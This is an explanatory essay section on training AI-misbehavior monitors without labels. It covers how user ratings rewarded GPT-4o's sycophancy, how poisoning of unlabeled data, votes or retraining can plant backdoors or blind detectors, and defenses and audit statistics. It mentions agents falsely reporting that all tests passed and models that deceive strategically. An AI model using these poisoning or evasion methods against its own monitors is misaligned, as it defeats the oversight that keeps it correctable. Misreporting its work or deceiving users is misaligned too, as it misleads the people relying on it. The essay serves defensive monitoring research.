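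## When users shape the training data: skewed feedback and poisoning

Most of the methods described so far use deployment traffic as is. But users write the prompts in that traffic, and some also rate the answers. Ordinary users may reward the wrong behavior without meaning harm. Attackers may insert examples or feedback to change what a model or monitor learns, which is called poisoning. The monitored model's own tendencies also determine which kinds of output the traffic contains.

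### Users who liked the wrong thing

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

In OpenAI's early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These included changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much the new reward contributed. A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

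The tests before release had a related flaw. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their reaction, partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users liked the model, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response. When a reward and a test both depend on what users like, the test is unlikely to expose a problem that users enjoy.

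A developer might use ratings as a weak source of labels for a monitor. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and Sheahan's work on worsening moods suggests that users' reactions contain some information about misbehavior. But ratings are biased in favor of failures that users don't notice. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 20% of the bad outputs they notice and 2% of ordinary good ones. If an agent falsely reports that all tests passed, the user is pleased, and perhaps only 1% of such reports get a thumbs-down. A monitor trained on these ratings would learn to score concealed failures as better than honest work, and collecting more ratings would reinforce that error.

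Users may also want what the developer is trying to prevent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of real chat logs, describes a user who responded positively when the model complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. Although the feedback was sincere, using it as a label would wrongly mark the model's misbehavior as acceptable.

### Why unlabeled data are exposed

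If an attacker adds a mislabeled example to an ordinary training set, a reviewer can find the error by comparing the label with the example. This check doesn't work for unlabeled data, because the attacker submits only the example and the learner assigns the label later. A person could review every example instead, but that would take about as much work as labeling them.

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) first demonstrated poisoning through unlabeled data, against image classifiers that learn from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. To make the classifier give a target image a particular wrong label, the attacker adds unlabeled images that change gradually from a real member of the wrong class into the target. The classifier labels the first of these correctly, then extends that label from each image to the next until it reaches the target.

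This attack undermines the assumptions that justify self-training. Lee's argument for pseudo-labels assumes that few examples lie between classes, and the attacker adds examples there. Wei and colleagues' theorem assumes that correctly labeled neighbors outweigh the errors, but the attacker chooses the neighbors.

Attacks that poisoned 0.1% of the unlabeled images succeeded 67% of the time, averaged over three datasets, and those that poisoned 0.5% succeeded 91% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, 0.1% is about 50 images. Comparable attacks that add only correctly labeled images to a supervised classifier's training set must poison 1% of it. The poisoned classifiers were as accurate as before on other images, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

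In these attacks, the attacker knew at least one labeled training example. Without that knowledge, only about half the attacks produced the intended label, even with 1% of the data poisoned, though all of them still made the classifier mislabel the target.

More accurate learning methods were also easier to poison. Carlini found that attacks usually succeeded against the three best methods but rarely against four older ones that were roughly 60% accurate. Stopping the best methods' training early made them less accurate and less vulnerable. Carlini suggests that better methods learn more from unlabeled data, which would include whatever an attacker adds to it. If so, progress in label-free learning could make monitors easier to poison.

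It is unclear how well the attack would carry over from images to transcripts. Something similar could happen without an attacker, though, because agents delete many kinds of files, from their own temporary files to documents the user needs. With enough intermediate cases, the label "fine" could spread from the harmless deletions to the harmful ones.

### Poisoning a monitor of network traffic

The closest precedent for poisoning a label-free monitor comes from network security. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that learned the normal traffic patterns of a large computer network. The detector used principal component analysis to find the four main directions in which traffic varied, treated variation along them as normal, and raised an alarm when traffic departed too far from them.

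An attacker planning to flood part of the network could first add erratic extra traffic there for a week. This increased the variance in that direction, so the detector came to treat it as normal and was more likely to miss the flood the following week. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data, twice as many when the attacker had added 4% to the traffic on the affected links, and 24% when the attacker had added 10%. Attackers who instead increased the volume gradually, by 5% a week for three weeks, had a 50% chance of evading detection. Using more principal components did not help the detector.

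Some detectors are harder to mislead. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik, 2020) tested a neural network that continually retrained on data from an industrial control system. In principle, poisoning could hide a few kinds of attack, but on a widely used dataset the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Kravchik suggests that detectors for physical systems are harder to poison than those for images or malware. Language-model transcripts are probably less constrained than physical-system readings, but this needs testing.

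### Changing a model with votes

Chatbot users can't normally edit training data, but some companies train on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that such training could let one user change a model for everyone. The user gets the model to answer truthfully on some attempts and falsely on others, then rewards the false answers.

Hillel and colleagues simulated this attack with small open models, using 2,000 ratings, 10% of them from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack. General ability barely changed. In another experiment, training on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of cases in which the model chose false financial news from 34% to 73%.

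Surprisingly, the attack worked even though ordinary ratings outnumbered the poisoned ones a hundred to one. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones push in unrelated directions and so don't oppose them. Researchers who study majority votes would call the attacker's errors coherent.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In most of these tests it went back to its original answers, and even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of solutions after training with 200 poisoned ratings. Under a different training method, the figures for the invented animal were 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the main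 result, but 11% is far below the 65% in that result.

Other work also suggests that large datasets offer less protection than one might expect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the training dataset. It studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in the prompt.

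Testing each stage of training separately can also miss poisoning. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90). Later training on clean human preferences seemed to remove it. In one version of this later training, poisoning 5% of the preferences had no meaningful effect by itself. But when the researchers poisoned both stages, the backdoor worked. A developer who retrains a monitor every month could find that each month's data looks harmless when tested alone, even if the combined data plants a backdoor.

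*ToxScreen* (2026) comes closer to the problem of a poisoned monitor. It is a collection of about 800 models with planted backdoors, some of which make the model misjudge whether something is safe. The backdoors work reliably and hardly affect performance on clean tasks. However, *ToxScreen* tests whether a defender can find the trigger, not whether someone could have planted it through unlabeled traffic.

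None of these experiments on images, networks and chatbots tests a monitor for AI misbehavior that trains without labels. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though one may exist. The results show that related systems have this weakness, but not what share of deployment traffic an attacker would need to poison such a monitor.

### The monitored model also shapes the sample

Even if every user is honest, the monitor learns from outputs produced by the model it monitors. A detector that treats typical behavior as normal will accept whatever the model does routinely. For example, a detector like the one for network traffic, if trained only on MiniMax-M2.5's runs on Commit0, could learn that looking up the project's history is normal.

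The problem gets worse if the developer also uses the monitor's verdicts to train the model. Suppose a batch contains 30 blatant cases of misbehavior and 20 disguised ones. The monitor catches 80% of the blatant cases and 10% of the disguised ones, so it flags 26 of the 50. If training on these verdicts eliminates 90% of the blatant cases but none of the disguised ones, the next batch contains 3 blatant cases and 20 disguised ones.

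| | First batch | Next batch |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases of misbehavior | 50 | 23 |
| Cases the monitor flags | 26 | about 4 |
| Share of cases it catches | 52% | 19% |

The number of flags has fallen by 83%, although misbehavior has fallen by only 54%. The next monitor will learn from a sample in which most of the misbehavior is labeled "fine". These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

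### Limiting each user's share

One defense is to limit how much data any one person can contribute. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how well this protects a very simple detector. The detector flags any example that is more than a set distance from the average of recent examples, and it updates the average with each example it accepts. An attacker can move the average towards a planned attack by repeatedly adding examples just within that distance.

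Suppose the attacker controls a share $\nu$ of the traffic and has moved the center by $D$ radii. Each poisoned example pulls the center one radius further out, while honest examples pull it back by $D$ on average. The center stops moving when these forces balance:

$$\nu \cdot 1 = (1-\nu)\,D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can move the center at most about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov found that 20 kinds of real web attack lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so hiding them would require between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of an attack that should have needed 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

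This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks. A share of 0.1% would move the center by at most a thousandth of a radius, yet it was enough for most of Carlini's attacks. In a simple average, every honest example limits how far an attacker can move the result, but a neural network can change its answer to one kind of input while leaving the others almost unchanged. The limit also has to apply to people and not just accounts, because if each account may supply 0.1% of the data, an attacker with 55 accounts can supply 5.5%.

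Kloft and Laskov consider a limit on traffic insufficient by itself, so they also propose pausing updates and restoring a safe version when the detector raises too many false alarms. A developer could estimate a monitor's false-alarm rate fairly easily because almost all outputs are harmless. But a real surge in misbehavior would also increase alarms, and might stop the updates when the monitor most needed them.

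All of this requires provenance, a record of where each example came from. Developers can use it to enforce limits and remove a suspicious account's data before retraining. Clustering can sometimes connect accounts that look unrelated, as when Anthropic discovered a coordinated spam operation through Clio. But no one seems to have measured how much provenance reduces poisoning of a monitor. Provenance also does little about sincere but misguided ratings, which come from real users, or about the model's own habits, since the model writes all the outputs.

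### Robust estimates can erase rare misbehavior

Robust estimation calculates averages, directions and similar quantities so that a few extreme examples can't change them much. In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) replaced the network detector's principal component analysis with a robust alternative. The new detector resisted poisoning and raised considerably fewer false alarms when its data were poisoned.

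That detector could ignore extreme examples because it only needed to learn what normal traffic looked like. A monitor can't ignore them if it searches for misbehavior among the main directions of variation, as HaloScope does for false answers. Suppose an attacker inserts a cluster that makes up 1% of the outputs, at a distance of 10 from the rest. A cluster with a share $p$ of the outputs, at a distance $d$, adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance, so this one adds $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100$, or about 1.0. An even split between two topics at a distance of 2 adds about the same amount, so the direction toward the cluster could easily become one of the main ones.

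A simple robust method clips distances at 3, treating anything further away as if it were at 3. The inserted cluster then adds only $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 9$, or about 0.09, but genuine misbehavior can look the same as that cluster.

| Cluster containing 1% of outputs | Variance added | After clipping at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison at distance 10 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Misbehavior at distance 10 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
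| Misbehavior at distance 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

After clipping, the estimator can't distinguish these clusters from one another. The topic split still adds 1.0, about 11 times as much as any of them, so clipping removes the poison from the main directions. But it also hides misbehavior that would have stood out. Raising the limit to 10 would let both the poison and the misbehavior back into the main directions.

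A more sophisticated estimator can't fully avoid this conflict. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) describe a dataset in which half the examples are real and half are fake copies shifted by a large distance. Nothing in the data shows which half is real. A 1% cluster is similarly ambiguous, though the situation isn't quite the same. They point out that fake data must usually look very different from real data to affect the result much, so an algorithm can separate it out. But rare misbehavior may also look very different from the rest of the data.

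### Watching how labels spread during training

Another defense, from Carlini, uses how predictions change during training. He noticed that an ordinary image's predicted label depends on many other images, while the labels of poisoned images depend mainly on one another. The defense therefore records the classifier's predictions after each pass through the data and looks for small groups of images in which a change in one prediction is soon followed by a similar change in another.

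The defense found every poisoned image. It flagged no clean images when the attacks had succeeded, and 0.1% of them when the attacks had failed. The developer then removes the flagged images and trains again, which doubles the training time. Carlini expects later attacks to defeat this defense, since he designed it for the attack he had just invented.

The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates. This could be a serious problem for a monitor, because agents often repeat themselves, as in the `git log` cluster found with Hodoscope. If near-identical actions influenced one another's labels during training, the defense might discard them as poison. Having a person examine a suspicious group before removing it would be safer.

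### Keeping a trusted labeled core

A small set of gold labels that outsiders can't influence makes it easier to remove poison while keeping examples of misbehavior. Charikar and colleagues show how this could work in theory. An algorithm produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, then uses the gold-labeled examples to choose among them. The number of gold-labeled examples needed grows only logarithmically with the list's length.

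Even the best candidate can still be inaccurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms could produce only rough candidates, so the final answer was rough too. The verified examples must also come from the distribution that the developer wants to learn. A monitor therefore needs verified examples of misbehavior, which are scarce.

The experimental evidence that adding labels protects against poisoning is mixed. Carlini poisoned 0.1% of the unlabeled images in CIFAR-10 and increased the number of labeled images from 40 to 4,000. Successful attacks fell from 5 out of 8 to 1 for one learning method and to 2 for another, but stayed at 7 out of 8 for FixMatch, the most vulnerable of the three. On a dataset of house numbers, extra labels made little difference for any of the three methods. Eight attempts per setting give only rough estimates, but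 a hundredfold increase in labels didn't guarantee protection.

Trusted labels also have to keep enough influence over training. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI still had its main reward signal, but the new signals weakened its influence. A developer can prevent this by giving trusted examples a fixed share of every training batch, so that adding more unlabeled traffic doesn't reduce their weight. Arazo and colleagues did something similar to counteract confirmation bias.

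## Checking a monitor that was trained without labels

A developer needs trusted labels to find out whether a monitor works, even if nobody attacks it. Most label-free methods also use some labels to make choices that the unlabeled data can't settle.

### Labels in label-free methods

| Method | What gold labels or human judgments decided |
|---|---|
| Snorkel | How users wrote their rules, with a small labeled development set to consult |
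| Weaver | The thresholds for turning scores into votes, and the estimated share of correct answers |
| HaloScope | The layer, the number of directions and the threshold for pseudo-labels |
| Contrast-consistent search | The orientation of the probe and, in the stress tests, the layer |
| Internal Coherence Maximization | On TruthfulQA, which answers had to share a label |
| Self-training on reasoned verdicts | Whether each round had improved the monitor |
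| Majority-vote training | When to stop, before performance collapsed |
| Hodoscope | Whether each cluster of actions was misbehavior |

Some of these choices need few labels. Five are often enough to orient a good probe, for example. HaloScope used 100 labeled answers to choose its settings on TruthfulQA, about one for every five of its 512 unlabeled answers.

Du and colleagues also compared AUROCs to decide which part of a layer HaloScope should read. They apparently did this on the test questions, because the best scores in this comparison are identical to their main results. With OPT 6.7B on TyDiQA-GP, HaloScope scored 81.0 when it read the output of the feedforward part of the layer, but 75.7 when it read the output of the whole block. The best competing method scored 75.3, so nearly all of HaloScope's lead depended on this choice.

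In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used eight language datasets to measure how much the choice of settings matters for methods that, like Snorkel, train on noisy labels from rules. When they used clean labels to choose settings, every method beat the noisy labels it had learned from. When they used noisy labels instead, the methods barely beat those labels and did no better than with random settings.

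Stopping a run in time also requires a trusted score. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that majority-vote training on a large set of competition problems worked for about 400 to 600 steps before accuracy on new problems collapsed. They recommend using a small labeled validation set to find when accuracy peaks. The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward and in the model's divergence from its original version. A developer can measure both without labels, but an alarm based on them would go off only after the collapse had begun.

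He and colleagues propose using the training step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training with gold labels. They define collapse as the point where the majority-vote reward matches the gold reward less than 1% of the time, so finding that step requires gold labels, although they say the indicator needs no ground truth.

### Why failures stay silent

A training score measures how well a model fits its training signal, so it can improve while the model gets worse. In experiments by He and colleagues, the majority-vote reward kept rising while its accuracy and the model's performance on new problems fell. Some other rewards led to obvious failures, such as very short answers or repetitive text, but the decline with majority voting was more gradual.

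When a monitor is deployed, reviewers read the outputs it flags, so they notice false alarms, but they have no reason to read the outputs it passes. If the number of flags falls, the model may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a label-free monitor for AIs that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. They warn that its flaws could go unseen until it fails catastrophically.

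### Checks and what they miss

The easiest check is to plant a distractor, as Farquhar and colleagues did with "Banana" and "Shed". The developer adds one of two words at random to each transcript, retrains the monitor, and measures how well its verdicts predict which word was added. This needs no gold labels because the developer already knows which word each transcript contains. If the verdicts predict the word, the training method is easily swayed by irrelevant features. A negative result rules out only the distractor tested.

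Good accuracy also does not rule out a distractor. When Alice gave wrong answers about companies, the standard methods stayed accurate, but a plot of the activations showed four clusters, which a detector could have split either by the correct topic or by Alice's answer. Plotting the activations is therefore useful even when a monitor is accurate.

A second check is to train the monitor several times, with different random starting points and different prompts, and compare the verdicts. This also needs no gold labels. Large disagreements show that the data don't determine what the monitor learns, though they don't show which version is right.

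Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. Comparing runs of contrast-consistent search would have exposed the problem with "Banana" and "Shed", but when the prompt stated Alice's opinion, most runs agreed in predicting it. A strong distractor can therefore make a method look more stable. When outside researchers reran Internal Coherence Maximization, accuracy drifted down during a single run. Repeating runs can't reveal this kind of instability unless someone scores the labels along the way.

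To test whether the monitor catches misbehavior, a developer can add staged cases of it to the traffic. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 staged cases, it catches about 80% of that kind of misbehavior, give or take 8 percentage points. It may do much worse on other kinds. One Anthropic monitor would have passed this check easily because it flagged every synthetic transcript, but it flagged almost none of a skilled tester's best attacks.

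The developer should add these cases after training. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a million outputs contain 100 bad ones, so adding 100 more before training would double the prevalence and make the method's task easier than it will be in practice.

Testing a monitor on a new domain can reveal that it has learned a quirk of its training data, but not that it relies on a shortcut that works in both domains, such as treating every dangerous-looking command as unauthorized. Canavan and colleagues expect standard benchmarks such as GSM8K to give overoptimistic results, and recommend datasets that contain the difficulties of the intended use. They add that even their own stress tests may omit some difficulties of real tasks.

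All of these checks use examples or distractors that somebody chose. To measure how well the monitor works on the traffic itself, people have to label a random sample of it.

### What a random audit can establish

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are bad. The monitor flags 10,000 outputs, including 800 of the bad ones. The developer knows only the number of flags.

The first quantity to estimate is precision, the share of flags that are correct. If reviewers label $n$ randomly chosen flags and find that a share $p$ are bad, the 95% margin of error is about

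$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 400 labels, the margin of error is at most 4.9 percentage points, whatever the precision is. In this example the true precision is 8%, so the margin is about 2.7 points. The reviewers would typically find 32 bad outputs among the 400 and conclude that the monitor had caught between about 530 and 1,070 bad outputs in total.

Estimating how many bad outputs the monitor missed is much harder. The 990,000 unflagged outputs contain 200 bad ones. If reviewers label 3,000 at random, they will find no bad outputs about 55% of the time. To see what this result rules out, let $m$ be the share of unflagged outputs that are bad. The chance of finding none in $n$ labels is $(1-m)^n$, which falls to 5% when

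$$m \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{3{,}000} = 0.1\%.$$

Since 0.1% of 990,000 is 990, the audit shows with 95% confidence only that the monitor missed no more than about 990 bad outputs, which is nearly as many as there are in total. Even if the developer knew that the monitor had caught exactly 800 bad outputs, they could conclude only that it had caught between 45% and 100% of them.

To lower the limit to 100 misses, reviewers would have to label about 29,700 unflagged outputs and find no misbehavior. Anthropic's specialists read 50 trajectories a week, and at that rate the labeling would take more than 11 years.

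Reviewers' mistakes can also inflate the estimate. If they wrongly call one in 1,000 harmless outputs bad, they will report about three bad outputs in the sample of 3,000. The developer will then estimate 990 misses, almost five times the true number. A second reviewer should therefore check every output that the first one calls bad, which adds little work because there are so few.

### Choosing which outputs to audit

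Reviewers can get a better estimate from the same 3,000 labels if the monitor's scores are informative, for example if 180 of the 200 misses are among the 20,000 outputs that scored just below the threshold. The developer can then use stratified sampling, which divides the unflagged outputs into groups by score and samples each group separately.

| Unflagged outputs | Number | Bad | Labels | Bad outputs found, on average | Misses implied by each one found |
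|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20,000 | 180 | 1,500 | 13.5 | 13 |
| All others | 970,000 | 20 | 1,500 | 0.03 | 647 |

The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 257 with simple random sampling to about 124. Simple random sampling would need more than four times as many labels to reach the same standard error.

But stratified sampling weakens the worst-case guarantee. If none of the 1,500 labeled outputs from the larger group is bad, that group could still contain as many as 1,940 bad outputs, about twice the limit from the simple random sample. Stratified sampling therefore works well for counting near misses but poorly for ruling out misbehavior that the monitor scores as completely harmless.

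Score-weighted sampling works similarly but without separate groups. Each draw selects output $i$ with probability $q_i$, which is higher for more suspicious outputs. If $y_i$ is 1 for a bad output and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated number of misses after $n$ draws is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{draws}} \frac{y_i}{q_i}.$$

Dividing by $q_i$ corrects for having sampled suspicious outputs more often. The estimate is right on average as long as every output has some chance of selection. But a single bad output with a very low score can change the estimate drastically, so a developer shouldn't make the selection probabilities too small. Using a different monitor's scores to choose the sample may also help if the two monitors don't make the same mistakes.

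### Training on a few labels instead

The 400 labels from the flagged outputs contain about 32 bad examples, which a developer could use to train a new probe. Finding 32 by reading random traffic would take about 32,000 labels. So even a poor monitor can make labeling much cheaper, although the examples it finds will be of kinds it already catches. (The developer then needs other labels to test the new probe.)

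In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on between 1 and 10 positive examples and many negative ones. A developer could do much the same, using ordinary traffic as the negatives. One task was to detect spam emails, with 1,750 negatives. The other, with 340 negatives, used MASK, a test in which pressure from the prompt leads a model to contradict what it said when asked neutrally.

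Using all the negatives worked better than using equal numbers of each class, raising AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes caught 9 percentage points more of the spam and 3 points more of the dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC advantage almost disappeared. On text-message spam, which the probes had not been trained on, the extra negatives slightly raised AUROC but lowered the share of spam caught by 3 percentage points.

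Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. Generating 10 or 20 times as many lowered performance, perhaps because the probes learned the generator's style.

These results are encouraging for developers who have found a few cases of misbehavior, but the word "reliable" in the title is too strong. The reported gains are averages for the five probe designs with the highest AUROC, and a developer with three bad examples couldn't tell which designs those were. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model, and the test sets were half positive, unlike deployment traffic.

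A developer with no real examples can ask a language model to write synthetic ones. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations from four language models and tested them on 14 separate datasets. The probes had to detect whether a situation was high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, or whether a reply followed the user's instructions. These are the results with Gemma-3-27B when the generator's prompt described the kinds of conversation in the test sets.

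| Concept | Examples before gains level off | AUROC lost with 80 examples instead of 590 | AUROC on other kinds of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 110–170 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 110–350 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | 350 to over 590 | 0.08–0.21 | 0.80 |

Following instructions is the closest of the three to what a monitor of AI agents has to judge, and it needed the most data. The difficulty was that a probe trained on one kind of failure, such as refusing without a reason, did worse on others, such as contradicting a document the user supplied. No single kind was much harder to learn, since a probe made half of its eventual improvement on a typical kind with only about 11 examples. The last column measures transfer between kinds of failure, using only synthetic conversations.

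Checkervarty turns transfer into a rough rule for planning. If a concept covers $K$ kinds of conversation and a probe trained on one kind has an AUROC of $T$ on the others, a mixed dataset needs about

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a dataset of the single kind under test. For following instructions, with $K = 6$ and $T = 0.80$, this gives 3, while the measured value was about 5. The rule was within a factor of two on 8 of 13 datasets when the training examples were synthetic, and on 12 of 14 when they were real.

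More synthetic data can't replace knowledge of what to look for. The instruction probes averaged an AUROC of 0.71 with 590 examples when the prompt defined only the general concept, compared with 0.84 when it listed the kinds of failure. Probes trained on real examples from the test distributions reached 0.98. The synthetic probes also relied on some real labels, because Checkervarty used between 290 and 1,908 real labeled conversations per concept to decide when to stop training. The test sets were balanced, and language models supplied most of the labels, so the results indicate relative difficulty but not how much data it would take to catch rare misbehavior.

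### When labels are the cheaper option

If a developer needs labels to tune a label-free method, training directly on those labels may work better. Zhu and colleagues found that it did on most of their datasets once there were more than about 10 clean labels per class. Even when they continued training the noisy-label methods on the clean labels, the methods barely beat a simple baseline that trained on the noisy labels and then the clean ones.

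Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply in *Stronger Than You Think* that those datasets were too easy. On two tasks, one with 31 categories and one with 77, a model trained only on clean labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match the best method that combined clean labels with rules. The third task was to find unfair clauses in terms of service, where more than 90% of sentences belonged to one class. With 200 clean labels, training on labels alone still scored about 5 points below the combined method.

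The third result is more relevant to monitoring because its classes are so unequal in size. But a law graduate student wrote its rules after studying 24 labeled sentences, and the rule writers for the larger tasks had 250 labeled examples. Together, the two papers suggest that unlabeled data are most useful after someone has learned from labeled examples what to look for.

For most misbehavior that reviewers can recognize, collecting a few dozen labels is probably a better first step than building a more elaborate unlabeled signal. A developer can add the unlabeled data afterwards and keep it only if it improves the monitor's performance on labeled examples set aside for testing. Relying on an unlabeled signal makes more sense when reviewers can't judge the outputs, or when a concept covers many kinds of behavior and training on one kind doesn't help the monitor detect the others.

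### When nobody can supply the labels

Sometimes a correct label can't be obtained at any price. Smith and colleagues argue that this is true of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They distinguish it from simpler misleading behavior. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

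A single transcript may not show whether a model is trying to deceive the user or repeating a behavior that has worked before, so a reviewer would have to run experiments. A dog might whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out and play. If it keeps doing this when its owner is clearly skeptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A researcher can likewise change what a model has reason to believe about the user and see whether its false statement changes. Doing this carefully for every label would be far slower than reading transcripts.

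Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and expect none to be enough alone. Researchers could ignore a model's intent and label only whether it said something it believed to be false, but they would still need to know what it believed. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which works for current models but may not for future ones. Training a model to deceive leaves the same doubts about its beliefs and motives. Researchers could also train a detector on simple lies, but they would need examples of strategic deception to test whether it generalizes.

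For some purposes, a developer can instead ask a question with an observable answer. For example, a log can show whether an agent deleted a file the user had asked it to keep, even if nobody can determine why.
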